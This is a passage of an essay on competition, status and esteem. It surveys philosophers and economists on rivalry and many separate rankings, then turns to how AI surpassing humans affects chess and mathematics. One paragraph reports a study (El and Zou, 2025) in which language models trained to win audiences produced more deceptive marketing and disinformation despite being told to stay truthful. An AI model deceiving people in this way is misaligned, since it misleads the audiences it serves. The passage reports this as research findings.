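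Competition can also destroy the conditions that make it informative. The sociologist William Davies writes that Hayek and his allies valued markets because competition kept the future uncertain. Later free-market thinkers, he says, came to see all of society as one contest, in which the rich could fairly turn money into political influence or legal power. He compares the result to a football league whose top team has bought the referee and the journalists as well as the best coaches. Such a league no longer shows which team is best, because that takes judges who aren't competing for the same prizes.

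### Opponents who may stay

In *Justice Is Conflict* (2000), the philosopher Stuart Hampshire rejected Plato's ideal of harmony, both for a city and for a person. Plato wanted the guardians of his city to feel one another's losses as a single body feels pain. Hampshire thought people would always hold conflicting values, partly because they have different histories and partly because even one person can feel torn between loyalty and fairness. He believed that no argument would settle all these conflicts, but that people could share a procedure for dealing with them, which he summed up in the legal maxim "hear the other side". He thought individuals deliberate in much the same way, by weighing opposed considerations in their own minds.

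In *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), the political theorist Chantal Mouffe distinguishes enemies, whom people want to destroy, from adversaries, whose ideas they fight but whose right to defend those ideas they accept. Democratic adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what these require. Mouffe thinks politics can turn enemies into adversaries but can never remove the possibility of hostility. She warns that when the main parties agree on almost everything, voters who want an alternative may turn to leaders who offer them an enemy.

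If a city wants to dam a valley for drinking water and farmers want to keep their land there, one side will lose something important, however much they like each other. A game like chess can't replace this conflict, because they disagree about the valley itself. A society with scarce land and more than one idea of a good life will have real conflicts like this, but a fair hearing and proper compensation can keep the harm to the losers small.

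Hampshire makes a stronger case that conflict is hard to avoid than that it is valuable. If the farmers and the city freely agreed, he would have no reason to make them quarrel. Mouffe would be more suspicious and ask whose objections the agreement left out. Her suspicion is a good reason to keep opposition legal and give voters a real choice, but not to create disagreements where people have none.

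Opposition also protects freedom. In an essay about whether people could trust advanced AI with great power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that people don't trust one another with it either. They have never all had the same values, and they live together partly through checks and balances, so they don't have to find out what their neighbours would do as dictators. Kant saw the same problem when he wrote that people need a master to restrain them, but any master is human and needs a master too.

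The main protection for people here is the ability to resist. A court can restrain a government even in years when it strikes down no laws, because ministers know it could. A free society therefore needs rivals with enough power to fight if they must, but it doesn't need them to fight constantly. It could safely do without such rivals only if it knew that its current rulers and all their successors would always rule well. Carlsmith adds that a balance of power isn't enough by itself, since even perfectly balanced powers could all be indifferent to everyone else's welfare.

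### Too little selection or too much

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that hardly anything now tests a society's deeper habits, although elections test governments and markets test firms. In *Our Big Oops*, he describes culture as a product of natural selection, in which people copied one another's behaviour and groups with habits that worked replaced other groups. This process needs enough variety and failure to keep up with changing circumstances and random drift in habits. Three hundred years ago, the world had hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease soon destroyed those that went badly wrong. Hanson argues that today one worldwide elite culture sets the norms, conditions change quickly, and cultures hardly ever die.

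He doesn't think this has held back technology, because a single firm can try a new machine. He worries instead about norms that people can't easily change on their own, and his main example is falling birth rates. If current trends continue, he expects the world's population and economy to shrink and innovation to stop, until small, inward-looking groups with many children, such as the Amish, take over. By his figures, these groups double every twenty years. At that rate, 400,000 people would become about 13 billion in three centuries.

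In *Dreamtime Social Games*, Hanson argues that safety also changes what earns people status. Hungry societies honour good hunters and threatened ones honour warriors, while secure elites, from the court at Versailles to the staff of Google, give more weight to wit, taste and likability. He says firms hoped prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, would identify their best-informed employees, but were disappointed that the winners tended to be awkward contrarians they didn't want to promote.

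A habit that is adaptive in Hanson's sense helps a group survive and spread, which is different from being good. A commenter on another of his posts, *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, pointed out that most people in 1500 would have been horrified to see women voting and owning land. If they had stopped their culture from drifting, they might have prevented some of the best changes since. Hanson can fairly reply that a culture has to survive to do any good. But people can notice that their numbers are falling and respond deliberately, for instance by making it easier to raise children, although governments that have tried this have had only modest success.

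Hanson mentions reviving war, poverty and disease as a way to restore selection, but he acknowledges that the costs would be severe and that it might not work. His argument requires different ways of life and some means by which failing ones lose followers, which can happen without violence. The kibbutzim, for example, gave up equal pay after many of their most productive members had left. Cultures wouldn't need to compete even in this way if people found another reliable way to correct bad norms, but Hanson thinks replacing natural selection would take even more radical changes.

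Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) describes the opposite danger, that intense competition destroys whatever people value but don't need in order to win. Alexander uses Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, as an image for a contest that nobody controls and everybody would like to stop. In one example, rats arrive on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. They multiply until food runs short. Some rats give up art to look for food, and slightly more of their young survive.

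A small difference in how many young survive is enough to remove almost all the art. Suppose each pair of artists raises 1.9 surviving young on average and each pair of non-artists raises 2.1. The ratio of non-artists to artists then grows by about 10.5% each generation. If 99% of the rats are artists at the start, artists are in the minority after 46 generations, and after 100 fewer than one rat in 200 is an artist. The island is still full and the rats are still hungry. They have permanently lost something they cared about, whereas rivals in an ordinary contest for rank waste effort.

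Alexander accepts that competition often serves people well. A coffee plantation has to please its customers and attract workers, so it can't treat either too badly. But if growers discover a pesticide that raises their yields and secretly makes customers ill, those who refuse to use it will lose business to those who do. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, found a similar effect when they optimised AI language models to win over simulated audiences. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. In simulated elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and on social media a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more. The models had been explicitly instructed to stay truthful, so the experiment shows that rewarding success alone can produce deception, though real audiences might catch more of the lies.

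A reply to Alexander, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, argues that he is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that people are completely selfish, and that niceness could win if they were only 95% selfish. The argument is encouraging for villages and professions, where people notice cheats and shun them. It helps less when competitors are fighting to survive, because a generous coffee grower who goes bankrupt leaves the trade to the others, even if most growers would like to be kind.

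Hanson and Alexander may both be right, since competition may push plantations to poison their customers while putting hardly any pressure on marriage customs. Alexander's preferred solution is a superintelligent machine that shares human values and permanently suppresses competition that threatens them. The machine would also suppress any rival able to correct it, so its values would have to be right from the start. Banning the pesticide is a more modest solution that would still let plantations compete on taste and price. Alexander agrees that laws and social codes can work this way, but doubts they will keep up with technology.

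### An army against nature

Other defenders of conflict care more about character than about inventions or checks on power. In *The Moral Equivalent of War*, the American philosopher William James (1910), a pacifist himself, wrote that other pacifists had failed to understand what people admire in war. He said hardly any Americans would vote to replace the Civil War in their history with a peaceful settlement, because its sacrifices and memories had become sacred to them. But he thought none would start another civil war to gain more sacrifices and memories like these.

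James wanted to keep four martial virtues: "intrepidity, contempt of softness, surrender of private interest, obedience to command". He thought a society devoted to comfort would deserve contempt and invite attack. As a substitute for war, he proposed conscripting all young people for some years into an "army enlisted against Nature". They would mine coal, work on fishing boats in December, build roads and skyscrapers, and wash dishes. He thought this would be fairer, because some people, by accident of birth, did nothing but hard labour while others did none. He hoped the conscripts would come home tough but not callous, and proud to have done their share.

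About twenty years later, after the First World War, the philosopher George Herbert Mead replied in *National-Mindedness and International-Mindedness*. Mead agreed that people could become hardy without war, but doubted that labour service would unite a nation as war does. As an experiment, he suggested getting ten or fifteen acquaintances to talk about someone they all admire, then about someone they all dislike, and noticing how much closer they feel in the second conversation. Hostility to a common enemy breaks down the barriers between people who normally compete, and Mead thought that no other social emotion could do this for a whole country and that nobody could create such devotion on demand. *A Call to Arms?* finds a similar pattern in the Cold War, when threats led some groups to rally around the flag.

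Mead proposed instead that people work out what interests they share by thinking, which he admitted is much harder than being angry at an enemy. Andrew Taggart (2026), in *The Spiritual Equivalent Of War*, objects to making an enemy even of nature and would turn the struggle inward, against the ego and the fear of death. That could teach courage and honesty. But a person can do it alone, so it would do little to replace the part of James's plan in which rich and poor haul nets on the same boat.

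A substitute for conflict can clearly foster courage and self-sacrifice without an enemy. A lifeboat crew goes out in a storm, obeys its coxswain and risks drowning for strangers, without hating anyone. James pointed to doctors and priests. But the work has to be necessary, as Mead saw. If a town with good dishwashers made its teenagers wash up by hand to toughen them, they would soon realize they were wasting their time.

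Obedience is a more doubtful virtue in a free society. James wanted the state to own its citizens as an army owns its soldiers, but people who have learned to obey without question may not insist on hearing the other side. The emotional unity of wartime carries the same risk. Mead pointed out that hostility also united the Ku Klux Klan, and that a cause can unite people best when it is too vague to discuss. This unity is the part of war that is hardest to replace and that a free society has the least reason to want. The farmers and the city can settle what happens to the valley without a common enemy, provided that both expect a fair hearing and can accept losing.

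## Can many separate rankings give everyone enough esteem?

People can accept losing more easily if they are good at something else. A common compromise between keeping rivalry and ending it is therefore to let people compete at many different things. For example, the runner who comes last may be the best baker in town. Whether this could work for everyone depends partly on how much esteem a person needs. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that people need to do better than others at something, while John Rawls thought they need companions who value what they do.

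### Jerry West comes to the village

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) imagines a man in an isolated mountain village who sinks 15 basketball shots out of 150. Everyone else there sinks only one, so they all think he is very good. When Jerry West, a star professional, turns up, the man still shoots as well as before but concludes that he was never much good. Nozick infers that people can judge how well they do something only by comparing it with what others do or could do. Leon Trotsky had predicted that under communism the average person would rise to the level of Aristotle or Goethe, but Nozick replies that such a person would still feel average.

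If Nozick is right, making people equal in one respect won't stop them from feeling inferior. He describes people as scoring themselves on many dimensions, such as wealth, intelligence and physical grace, and giving these dimensions different weights. If a government equalised wealth, people might start to care most about looks or athletic ability, and different people would then feel inferior. Nobody takes pride in having thumbs, because everyone has them. Similarly, students are proudest of getting into a famous college in their last months at school, before they move to a place where everyone else got in too. Nozick even worries that removing differences could make envy worse, because people who did badly on the few that remained would have nothing else to be proud of.

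Nozick's remedy is for people to value different things. Suppose Carla scores 80 for cooking and 40 for chess, and Dev scores the reverse. Carla gives cooking three-quarters of the weight and chess the rest, so by her reckoning she has 70 points and Dev has 50. Dev gives chess three-quarters of the weight and gets the opposite result. Each can think they are ahead without being mistaken. But Carla will find it hard to think well of herself if nobody else cares about cooking, so Nozick wants each person to do well at something that at least some others also think important. He doubts that a government could organise this, because if it campaigned against caring about money, people would start to rank one another by how much they had done for the campaign.

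In a footnote, Nozick admits some exceptions. He says it makes sense to want to be as wise or holy as possible, but it would be bizarre to want to be the holiest person alive. He thought this mattered more to individuals than to sociology. But the exceptions may be more common than he allowed. Most parents want to be good to their children without wanting to be the best parents on their street.

### An alto in the village choir

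In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) argued that people can have self-respect without doing better than others. By self-respect he meant a person's conviction that their plans are worth carrying out and their confidence that they can do it. He thought people can't keep up this conviction unless others appreciate their efforts, but that it is usually enough to belong to one group whose members share their interests and value what they do. He thought the absolute level of achievement didn't matter. For example, a village choir may sing badly by professional standards and still make its members feel that their singing is worthwhile.

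Rawls also thought that having many such groups would reduce envy, because people mostly compare themselves with others in their own group or a similar one. Society then divides into what he called "noncomparing groups", so members of a fishing club, for example, seldom compare their lives with those of opera-goers. In the just society he describes, members of different groups have the same basic rights when they meet as citizens, and the better off don't flaunt what they have. He accepted that rivals for a post may envy one another in any society. He also thought envy excusable when a society allows inequalities so large that they damage people's self-respect.

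The finding that respect in face-to-face groups predicts happiness better than income does fits Rawls's view well. But groups that never compare themselves with others may fail to notice injustice, as employees may when pay is secret. Rawls could reply that he was describing a society whose institutions are already fair. In other societies, people sometimes need to make painful comparisons to notice injustice.

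### The top tenth of something

Suppose that, as Nozick's view suggests, people need to excel, and that this means being in the top tenth of some field. A person has a 0.9 chance of missing the top tenth in any one field. If talents in different fields are independent, the chance of missing it in all of k fields is 0.9^k, so the chance of reaching it in at least one is

1 − 0.9^k.

If people's rankings in different fields are independent, the chance of being in the top tenth of at least one field is about 52% with 7 fields and 88% with 20. In a city of a million people ranked in 20 fields, about 122,000 would not be in the top tenth of any. With 50 fields, that number would fall to about 5,000.

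Talents in different fields tend to go together, because good health, good schooling and free time help people with almost everything. If the same people excelled in every field, the share of people who excel at something would stay at 10% however many fields there were. As a middle case, suppose half the city grew up with advantages that give them an 18% chance of reaching the top tenth in each field, while the other half have a 2% chance. With 20 fields, 98% of the advantaged half excel at something, but only 33% of the other half do. The overall share is about 66%, compared with 88% if talents were independent. The disadvantaged half would need about 105 fields to reach 88%, so giving them better schools and more free time might help more than adding fields.

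The calculation also makes the compromise look better than it is, because it compares each person with the whole city, including people who have never tried the activity. Chess players usually compare themselves with other chess players. If everyone joined exactly one club, a tenth of the population would be in the top tenth of their club, however many clubs the city had. If everyone joined three, at most 30% would be in the top tenth of at least one. Choosing a club that suits one's talents doesn't raise this limit, since the other members have done the same. Splitting one club of a thousand people into ten clubs of a hundred would create ten champions instead of one, but a hundred people would be in the top tenth either way.

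Having many rankings can therefore let most people do well compared with the general public, but not compared with those who share their interests. An average cellist in an amateur orchestra plays far better than her neighbours, which will please her if she or they think about it, but she is still average among the orchestra's players. The kind of appreciation Rawls described has no such limit, because the orchestra's members can value every player.

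### How large should the pond be?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dunbar's Function*, argues that people now compare themselves with far too many others. The title refers to the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, who used the relationship between group size and relative brain size in 36 genera of primates to predict a human group size of about 150. Yudkowsky doubts the exact number, noting that hunter-gatherer bands typically have 30 to 50 members and that groups of players in the online game *World of Warcraft* were most closely connected at about 50. But he accepts that minds of a given kind suit communities of a limited size. Few people meet a film star or a billionaire, yet the media show them so often that they seem to be competitors. In a small band, people would find it easier to be the best at something important.

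People can't solve this problem by inventing as many specialities as they like. Yudkowsky calls a speciality natural if it would arise even without too many people trying to enter the field. Newton could specialise in physics as a whole, but the subject has grown so much that even if the world had only one physicist, that person would now have to choose a part of it. Playing tennis with a football is an artificial speciality, and being the best at it is easy and means little. An academic who commented on Yudkowsky's essay had seen colleagues overspecialise so that they could stand out in a small field.

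Still, the distinction between natural and artificial isn't fixed. Basketball began in 1891 as an indoor exercise with two peach baskets, and at first so few people had heard of it that being its best player probably brought little admiration. An invented activity can earn admiration if other people come to find it hard and worth doing, but its inventor can't make them see it that way.

Yudkowsky thinks the modern world has many more than 50 natural specialities but far fewer than it has people, so eight billion people can't each be the world's best at something worthwhile. But they could form 160 million groups of 50, each with its own best baker. This works only while people judge by local standards, which is harder now that video brings stars like Jerry West to every village. Yudkowsky hopes that minds may one day keep track of so many people and subjects that everyone can belong to one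 community. Until then, he would rather change people's surroundings than rush to redesign their emotions.

### Moving to a smaller pond

In *The Melancholy of Subculture Society*, the writer known as Gwern describes subcultures as a way for people to have fewer competitors. Gwern imagines a single world culture that ranks everyone by how much money they have earned. The talents of pianists and cooks would count for nothing, and the average person would be miserable. With subcultures, a programmer can choose to compare herself only with other users of her favourite programming language, and an English Wikipedia editor can think about a few thousand other editors instead of 300 million Americans. Gwern thinks even someone near the bottom of such a group can be content if they know their place in it.

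Belonging to several overlapping status hierarchies may also make people less likely to fight. Gwern quotes a conversation in which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier made this point, drawing on work with gang members in Oakland. The psychologist Steven Pinker agreed, saying that if another driver insults him, he can remember that he is a Harvard professor, while a man whose only status is on the street might reach for a gun.

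This benefit comes from belonging to several groups at once, so someone who retreats into one subculture may lose it. Gwern points out that life is too short to succeed in both mainstream society and a demanding subculture, so the most devoted members tend to give up the mainstream and depend on a single, smaller ranking. Gwern also concedes that breaking up a culture might divide the status available in it. That seems right for people who want fame, since a small group can't provide much of it, but people who want a few others to understand their work may be better off there.

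Small groups can be oppressive too. Yudkowsky reports that the Hutterites divide their colonies because peer pressure stops controlling behaviour in groups of more than 150. Neighbours who are close enough to notice good work also notice lapses. Some groups also admire harmful behaviour. Gwern's examples of harmful subcultures include online fans of eating disorders, and someone who starves to win their esteem would be better off without it. Belonging to other groups gives people some protection. A singer with friends at work can leave a spiteful choir, but leaving a sect is much harder for someone whose family, job and friends are all tied to it.

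### Who breaks up a hierarchy?

Tarko gives an economic argument for Nozick's suspicion that governments are bad at producing variety. Like Hirsch and Frank, Tarko expects contests for status to become more prominent as societies grow richer. But the price of a positional good affects what people supply, and Tarko models this response as rent-seeking, in which people spend resources to capture the gains from something scarce. Suppose one club confers most of the prestige in a city and charges an enormous fee. Other people can see how much its members value that prestige, so they have a reason to start their own clubs. If a sailing club and a literary club catch on, prestige in the city no longer depends on joining the first club.

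In the model, markets break up the worst hierarchies in this way. They also make some positional goods disappear and turn the most damaging contests into more useful contests for prestige, a change Congleton also expected. Tarko thinks governments often prop up a single hierarchy instead. For instance, a state that reserved its senior posts for graduates of one academy would keep that academy on top however many rivals opened.

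Some hierarchies persist despite competition. *Why the Best Firms Charge Less*, a summary of work by the sociologist Joel Podolny, notes that the top investment banks have kept their positions for decades in a fiercely competitive market. A likely reason is that clients who can't judge quality directly rely on a bank's rank, which brings the leading banks more business and keeps them in the lead. Similarly, anyone can found a new college or club, but that doesn't make the public admire it. Markets therefore seem more likely to multiply hierarchies among hobbies than at the top of finance or education. Governments can also help break up a hierarchy, for example by opening senior posts to graduates of any college.

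### Ranking the rankings

Even when a society has many rankings, people value some rankings more than others. Two friends may accept that one cares about cooking and the other about chess, but strangers will still ask what they do for a living. Sogani (2025), in *Work, Social Status & Self-Esteem*, observes that we call a cleaner's promotion to manager a move up and a professor's change to security guard a move down. A call-centre worker can be brilliant at the job and never receive the praise that goes to a champion athlete. Pay reinforces the order, since managers in the European Union earn on average more than three times as much per hour as cleaners and labourers.

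The ranking of jobs can change, however. Sogani cites research by Richard Ocejo, who found that butchers, bartenders and hairdressers had gained prestige in parts of the United States as their jobs came to require more skill and invention. Sogani proposes making more jobs varied and demanding, giving care workers more say in how they look after people, and sharing out tasks such as cleaning so that nobody spends a whole career on them. Unlike assurances that all jobs are equal, these changes would give workers something to be proud of.

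Sogani nevertheless thinks even the best institutions might leave some people without enough esteem. Like Fukuyama, Sogani thinks praise does little for people who don't believe they have earned it. To deserve esteem, a person must do something difficult, and observers usually judge difficulty by how well other people manage. Sogani concludes that not everyone in a comparison group can earn esteem for the same thing, and that adding kinds of achievement makes it less likely that someone will earn none but can't rule it out.

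The claim about a single activity is too strong if people outside the group can admire its members, as when civilians admire a whole platoon of Marines. But Sogani is right that adding activities can't guarantee that everyone will succeed at one, since some people may find all of them too hard.

### People without a pond

In *Self-Esteem and Competition*, Gilabert supports having many kinds of merit but explains why some people would still lack esteem. Members compete within each group, and not everyone can come top of one. People also can't easily choose what to care about. Someone who has wanted to be a dancer since childhood, but dances badly, may get little comfort from a talent for accounting. Others have to take whatever work they can find, and if all of it is oppressive and earns no respect, the existence of better jobs hardly helps them.

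The hardest case is Nozick's example of a person who does worse than everyone else at everything others value. A friend might say that this person has done more with limited abilities than most people do with greater ones. Nozick points out that this is another comparison, and some people will do badly on it too.

Gilabert replies that self-esteem doesn't have to come from comparison. Each member of a jazz trio contributes something different and wants the others to play well. A scientist absorbed in a problem may not think about how she ranks. Gilabert also points to a classroom experiment, repeated many times, in which students worked in teams and each student's success depended on working well with the others. Their self-esteem rose and their prejudice fell. A boy who will never be the best at anything can still have a part in the school play that the others depend on. For that he needs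 a school that gives him the part and classmates who would miss him, and another prize would provide neither.

Having many separate rankings doesn't help someone who wants to rank above everyone overall. A man who wants to be the most admired person in the country won't be satisfied with being its best baker. The more people differ in what they admire, the less likely anyone is to hold the position he wants.

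## What would people compete for if machines did everything better?

Only one person can be a country's most admired citizen, however rich the country becomes. The economist John Maynard Keynes saw this limit when he imagined life after scarcity. His *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) separates absolute needs, such as food, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they feel only if satisfying them makes them superior to others. Keynes thought people might soon satisfy their absolute needs, but that the desire for superiority might be insatiable because it rises with the general standard of living.

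In 1930, John Maynard Keynes supposed that people a century later would be eight times better off on average. He concluded that, barring major wars and a large rise in population, the struggle for subsistence would then be over or nearly over. People would need to work no more than fifteen hours a week, and would want even that mainly out of habit. He still dreaded the change, because most rich people of his time who had no duties or ties had failed to use their leisure well.

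If one class of needs is insatiable, it isn't obvious how anyone could solve the economic problem. Keynes relied on a change in morals. Some people would go on blindly pursuing wealth, but the rest would no longer have to applaud them. Similarly, More's Utopians made chamber pots out of gold so that people wouldn't admire it. But people who stop admiring wealth will probably admire something else. Keynes expected them to honour those who know how to enjoy the day, and people could compete for that honour too.

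Incomes in rich countries have since grown about as much as Keynes expected, yet most full-time employees still work more than twice the fifteen hours a week he predicted. The desire for superiority may be part of the reason, but Obst's experiment suggests that rank explains only part of the wish for more income. People also want things that Keynes's contemporaries couldn't buy, such as heart surgery.

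Hirsch gave a reason to expect relative needs to become more important. The supply of positional goods can't grow with everything else, so he forecast that people would spend a growing share of their income on them. Suppose people spend 10% of their income on houses above the bay, whose number is fixed, and the output of everything else grows eightfold. Let s be the percentage by which people reduce their demand for these houses, relative to other goods, when the relative price rises by 1%. (Economists call s the elasticity of substitution.) The price has to rise until people want only as many houses as there are. This multiplies the ratio of spending on houses to spending on everything else by

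8^(1/s − 1).

If s is one half, the ratio rises from 1/9 to 8/9, so the houses take 47% of all spending. If s is 1, their share stays at 10%, and if s is 2, it falls to about 4%. Hirsch's forecast therefore holds for goods that people won't readily give up for something else. Even then, the money goes to whoever owned the houses first, so a growing share of spending doesn't by itself mean growing waste.

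### Where abundance stops

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) goes much further than Keynes. He supposes that humanity develops superintelligent machines safely and uses them well. He calls the resulting world "post-instrumental" because human effort no longer serves any practical purpose. People would lose more than paid work. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, explains that they would no longer need to exercise or study, because tiny robots could keep them fit while they slept and machines could put new skills directly into their brains.

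People could still compete for rank, because a machine could carry every runner over the finish line but couldn't make them all come first. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks Nick Bostrom underrates such limits (*Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, 2025). He names two that Bostrom discusses: positional goods, such as first place in a contest, and control over other people, which only a despot could always have.

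Attention would be scarce too. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, lists it with land, energy and positional goods among the things that may stay limited after machines can do most intellectual work. If everyone spends an hour a day singing and an hour listening to someone else sing, the average singer has an audience of one. If a few stars fill concert halls, most people sing to nobody, and if listeners prefer machines, human singers have even fewer listeners. Keynes feared that life in an age of leisure would be tolerable only for those who took part in the singing, and that few people could sing. With enough machines to teach them, everyone might learn to sing, but there would still be too few listeners.

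Some of the remaining rivalry would be a coordination failure, a situation that everyone involved would like to change but nobody can change alone. Two neighbours might each keep ordering their machines to build the taller tower until neither had any sunlight. A society that had solved its political problems, as Bostrom's has, could presumably enforce a limit of ten storeys. But if each neighbour really wants the taller tower, the limit would save their sunlight and still leave both of them unsatisfied.

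### Climbing Everest when you could fly

Bostrom mainly asks whether people would have any purpose in such a world, and he thinks games and sports could provide one. In *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that people can already take a helicopter to the top of Everest, but everyone knows it doesn't count as climbing. Like Suits's carpenter, climbers choose a harder way because they value the difficulty.

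Some people also want their efforts to make a difference to someone else. Bostrom suggests giving them "artificial purpose". For example, one person could arrange to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climb helps someone. Alexander finds this gimmicky but thinks a contest that a community cares about, such as the World Cup, would be more natural. A team of robots might play better football than Uruguay, but Uruguay's supporters want Uruguay to beat its rivals, so only its own players can give them what they want.

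But loyalty can do this without rivalry. Alexander also describes Bostrom's suggestion that people could honour their ancestors. If a grandmother hoped that her descendants would remember her, no machine can remember her on their behalf.

Alexander doubts that sport would keep its appeal if people understood it completely. Suppose a computer could predict exactly how much anyone could lift after two years of the best training. A few people with the right genes would compete to follow the programme perfectly, and missing one session for a funeral would put someone out of contention. If people had robot bodies, whoever could afford the best body would win. Organisers could assign bodies at random, but they would still have to decide which other advantages were unfair.

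Alexander prefers Bostrom's briefly mentioned idea of zones where utopia is suspended and a climber who falls can die. He asks what should happen if someone in a crevasse regrets going in and begs for rescue. People would disagree, and no machine could make both sides right, so Alexander suggests that politics might be another source of purpose. The conflict would be real because the losers would have to live under a rule they opposed, and some might die because of it.

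Hammerton's main complaint is that Bostrom offers no way to compare different kinds of value. On one well-known theory, a meaningful life has to produce something good, which is impossible if human effort is redundant. Bostrom replies that a life may get meaning from loving what is good, and that intense beauty and pleasure might make up for any missing meaning. But without a way to compare these values, we can't tell whether a utopia with wonderful music and no serious challenges would be good enough.

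### Ten thousand other plans for the mountain

Schwitzgebel thinks the future is more likely to have too much competition than too little. Evolution needs only inherited traits that affect how many descendants something leaves, and machines that copied themselves could have such traits. Once the members of one lineage reproduced faster than they died, their numbers would grow exponentially. Even beings that didn't want to reproduce would have to compete with them for energy and space. For example, someone who wanted to turn a mountain into candy might have to compete for it with ten thousand superintelligences.

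Expanding into space wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a population doubles every century and spreads out in all directions at nearly the speed of light. Between years 1,000 and 2,000, the distance it can reach doubles, so the volume available grows eightfold. The population grows about a thousandfold, so each member's share falls to less than a hundredth of what it was.

Schwitzgebel doesn't expect the competition to be hostile, since evolution often rewards cooperation. He thinks it would give everyone something difficult and important to do, and that a future without it would be unstable because a single fast-growing lineage could restart it. The instability is a good reason to doubt that abundance would last by itself, but it doesn't make the competition desirable. Nor does giving people something important to do, since a food shortage does that too. The rivals might not care about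 rank, only about getting enough energy to continue.

A society could try to stop such a lineage while it was still small. But it would have to watch everyone who could make copies, for as long as copying was possible, and whoever did the watching would have enormous power. People might reasonably accept some crowding to avoid that.

### Who would buy a handmade spoon?

Machines may compete with people for jobs. The economist Pascual Restrepo has studied what would happen to wages if AI could do nearly all valuable work. According to *New Survey*, an essay in The Algorithmic Bridge, he finds that wages would become tied to the cost of doing the same work with computers and that labour's share of total income would approach zero. If a machine could give an excellent cello lesson for two dollars, a human teacher could charge more only to pupils who cared that their teacher was human.

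Some pupils would probably care, but not necessarily because they wanted to outdo anybody. A mother keeps her son's drawing because he made it. Someone may buy a handmade mug because they admire the potter's skill, and they can still admire it if all their neighbours have one. The buyer of Veblen's silver spoon, however, is paying for exclusivity. High prices for human work in an automated economy therefore wouldn't prove that people were competing for status. To find out, researchers could offer people the same mug and vary separately whether a person made it and how many other people could have one. If buyers paid more for the human-made mug even when everybody could have one, they would be paying extra for something other than exclusivity.

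If wages fell far enough, many people would also lose their usual means of competing. An extra hour of work would earn almost nothing, so the house above the bay would go to whoever owned the machines, and later to their heirs. The race to overwork that Frank describes would end, even though people wanted the house as much as ever. The hierarchy would be fixed, with hardly any competition, and the people at the bottom would have good reason to prefer competing through overwork.

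Ruan points out that work gives people status, skills and company as well as wages, so replacing their wages wouldn't replace everything they had lost. Chess players and mathematicians have already experienced machines surpassing them at something they love.

### Chess after Deep Blue

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, and programs have become much stronger since. Under the rating system that chess players use, someone rated d points below their opponent can expect to score

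1/(1 + 10^(d/400))

points per game, where a win is worth 1 and a draw one half. The best programs are now roughly 800 points stronger than the best humans, so a world champion could expect about one point from a hundred games.

People kept playing chess after computers became better at it. By the end of 2022, Chess.com alone had more than 100 million registered members. Many of them rarely play, and many joined because of the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*, so the figure doesn't show that strong computers made chess more popular. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that computers made the game pointless. Spectators also still follow human champions, although programs play better chess.

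A contest between people can still be worth holding when machines are far stronger, provided that the organisers can stop players from using them. A player who secretly copies a computer's moves faces a ban, even though the moves are better than their own. Players want to beat one another, and spectators want to see what people can do.

Chess also suggests an answer to Alexander's worry about prediction. The formula gives two players with equal ratings half a point each, so accurate ratings make it easier to arrange games with unpredictable results. Leading players have made part of the game less interesting by memorising long sequences of opening moves that they have checked with computers, but players can change the rules. In 1996, the former champion Bobby Fischer introduced a version that shuffles the back-row pieces into one of 960 starting positions, and the former champion Magnus Carlsen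 has since promoted it.

A separate human championship doesn't help someone who wants to be the best at the game, not just the best human. The Go champion Lee Sedol lost a match to the program AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later. He explained that even if he became number one, there was something he couldn't defeat.

We can't learn from chess what happens when people compete at work that is useful to others. Nobody outside the game needed Kasparov's moves, so he didn't become less useful when a computer found better ones. Most players also never expected to earn a living from chess. Mathematicians, by contrast, solve problems that other people need solved, and many are paid for it.

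### A theorem can be proved first only once

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, using thousands of AI agents working in parallel for 88 hours. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports that they described solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. More than 7,000 people had signed the declaration within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026).

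Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the medallists, made the same Everest comparison as Alexander, saying that being dropped on the summit from the air is very different from climbing it (Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*). If understanding is what matters, mathematics needn't be win-lose, because a student who grasps a proof takes nothing from anyone else. The medallists fear that people will understand less if machines produce answers without the years of discussion that used to accompany them.

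Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, agreed with much of this but didn't sign. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) says that many mathematicians, including him, care mainly about solving problems and value understanding as a means to that. He recalls that when he was about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and failed, but discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers, which later helped him understand the subject in class. More than 200 years earlier, Leonhard Euler had settled the case Gowers started with. A problem can therefore be worth working on even if someone else has solved it, at least for a child who doesn't know that and has no career at stake.

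Professional mathematicians also compete for credit, which goes to whoever proves a theorem first. Bessis (2026) illustrates how strongly this affects them in *The fall of the theorem economy*. As he was leaving mathematics, he announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, hoping a younger mathematician would write out the proof. No one did, and he now thinks the announcement was a mistake because claiming the result removed anyone else's incentive to write it up.

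A machine can win many such prizes at once. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 preprints containing new results. In *Slopocalypse*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit explains that OpenAI tried its model on 4,000 open problems, and he compares the release to grabbing as many chips as possible from the table. An advisory group called AGMAI had asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on their private models. But a company that stopped would leave the problems to its competitors, so this too may be a coordination failure.

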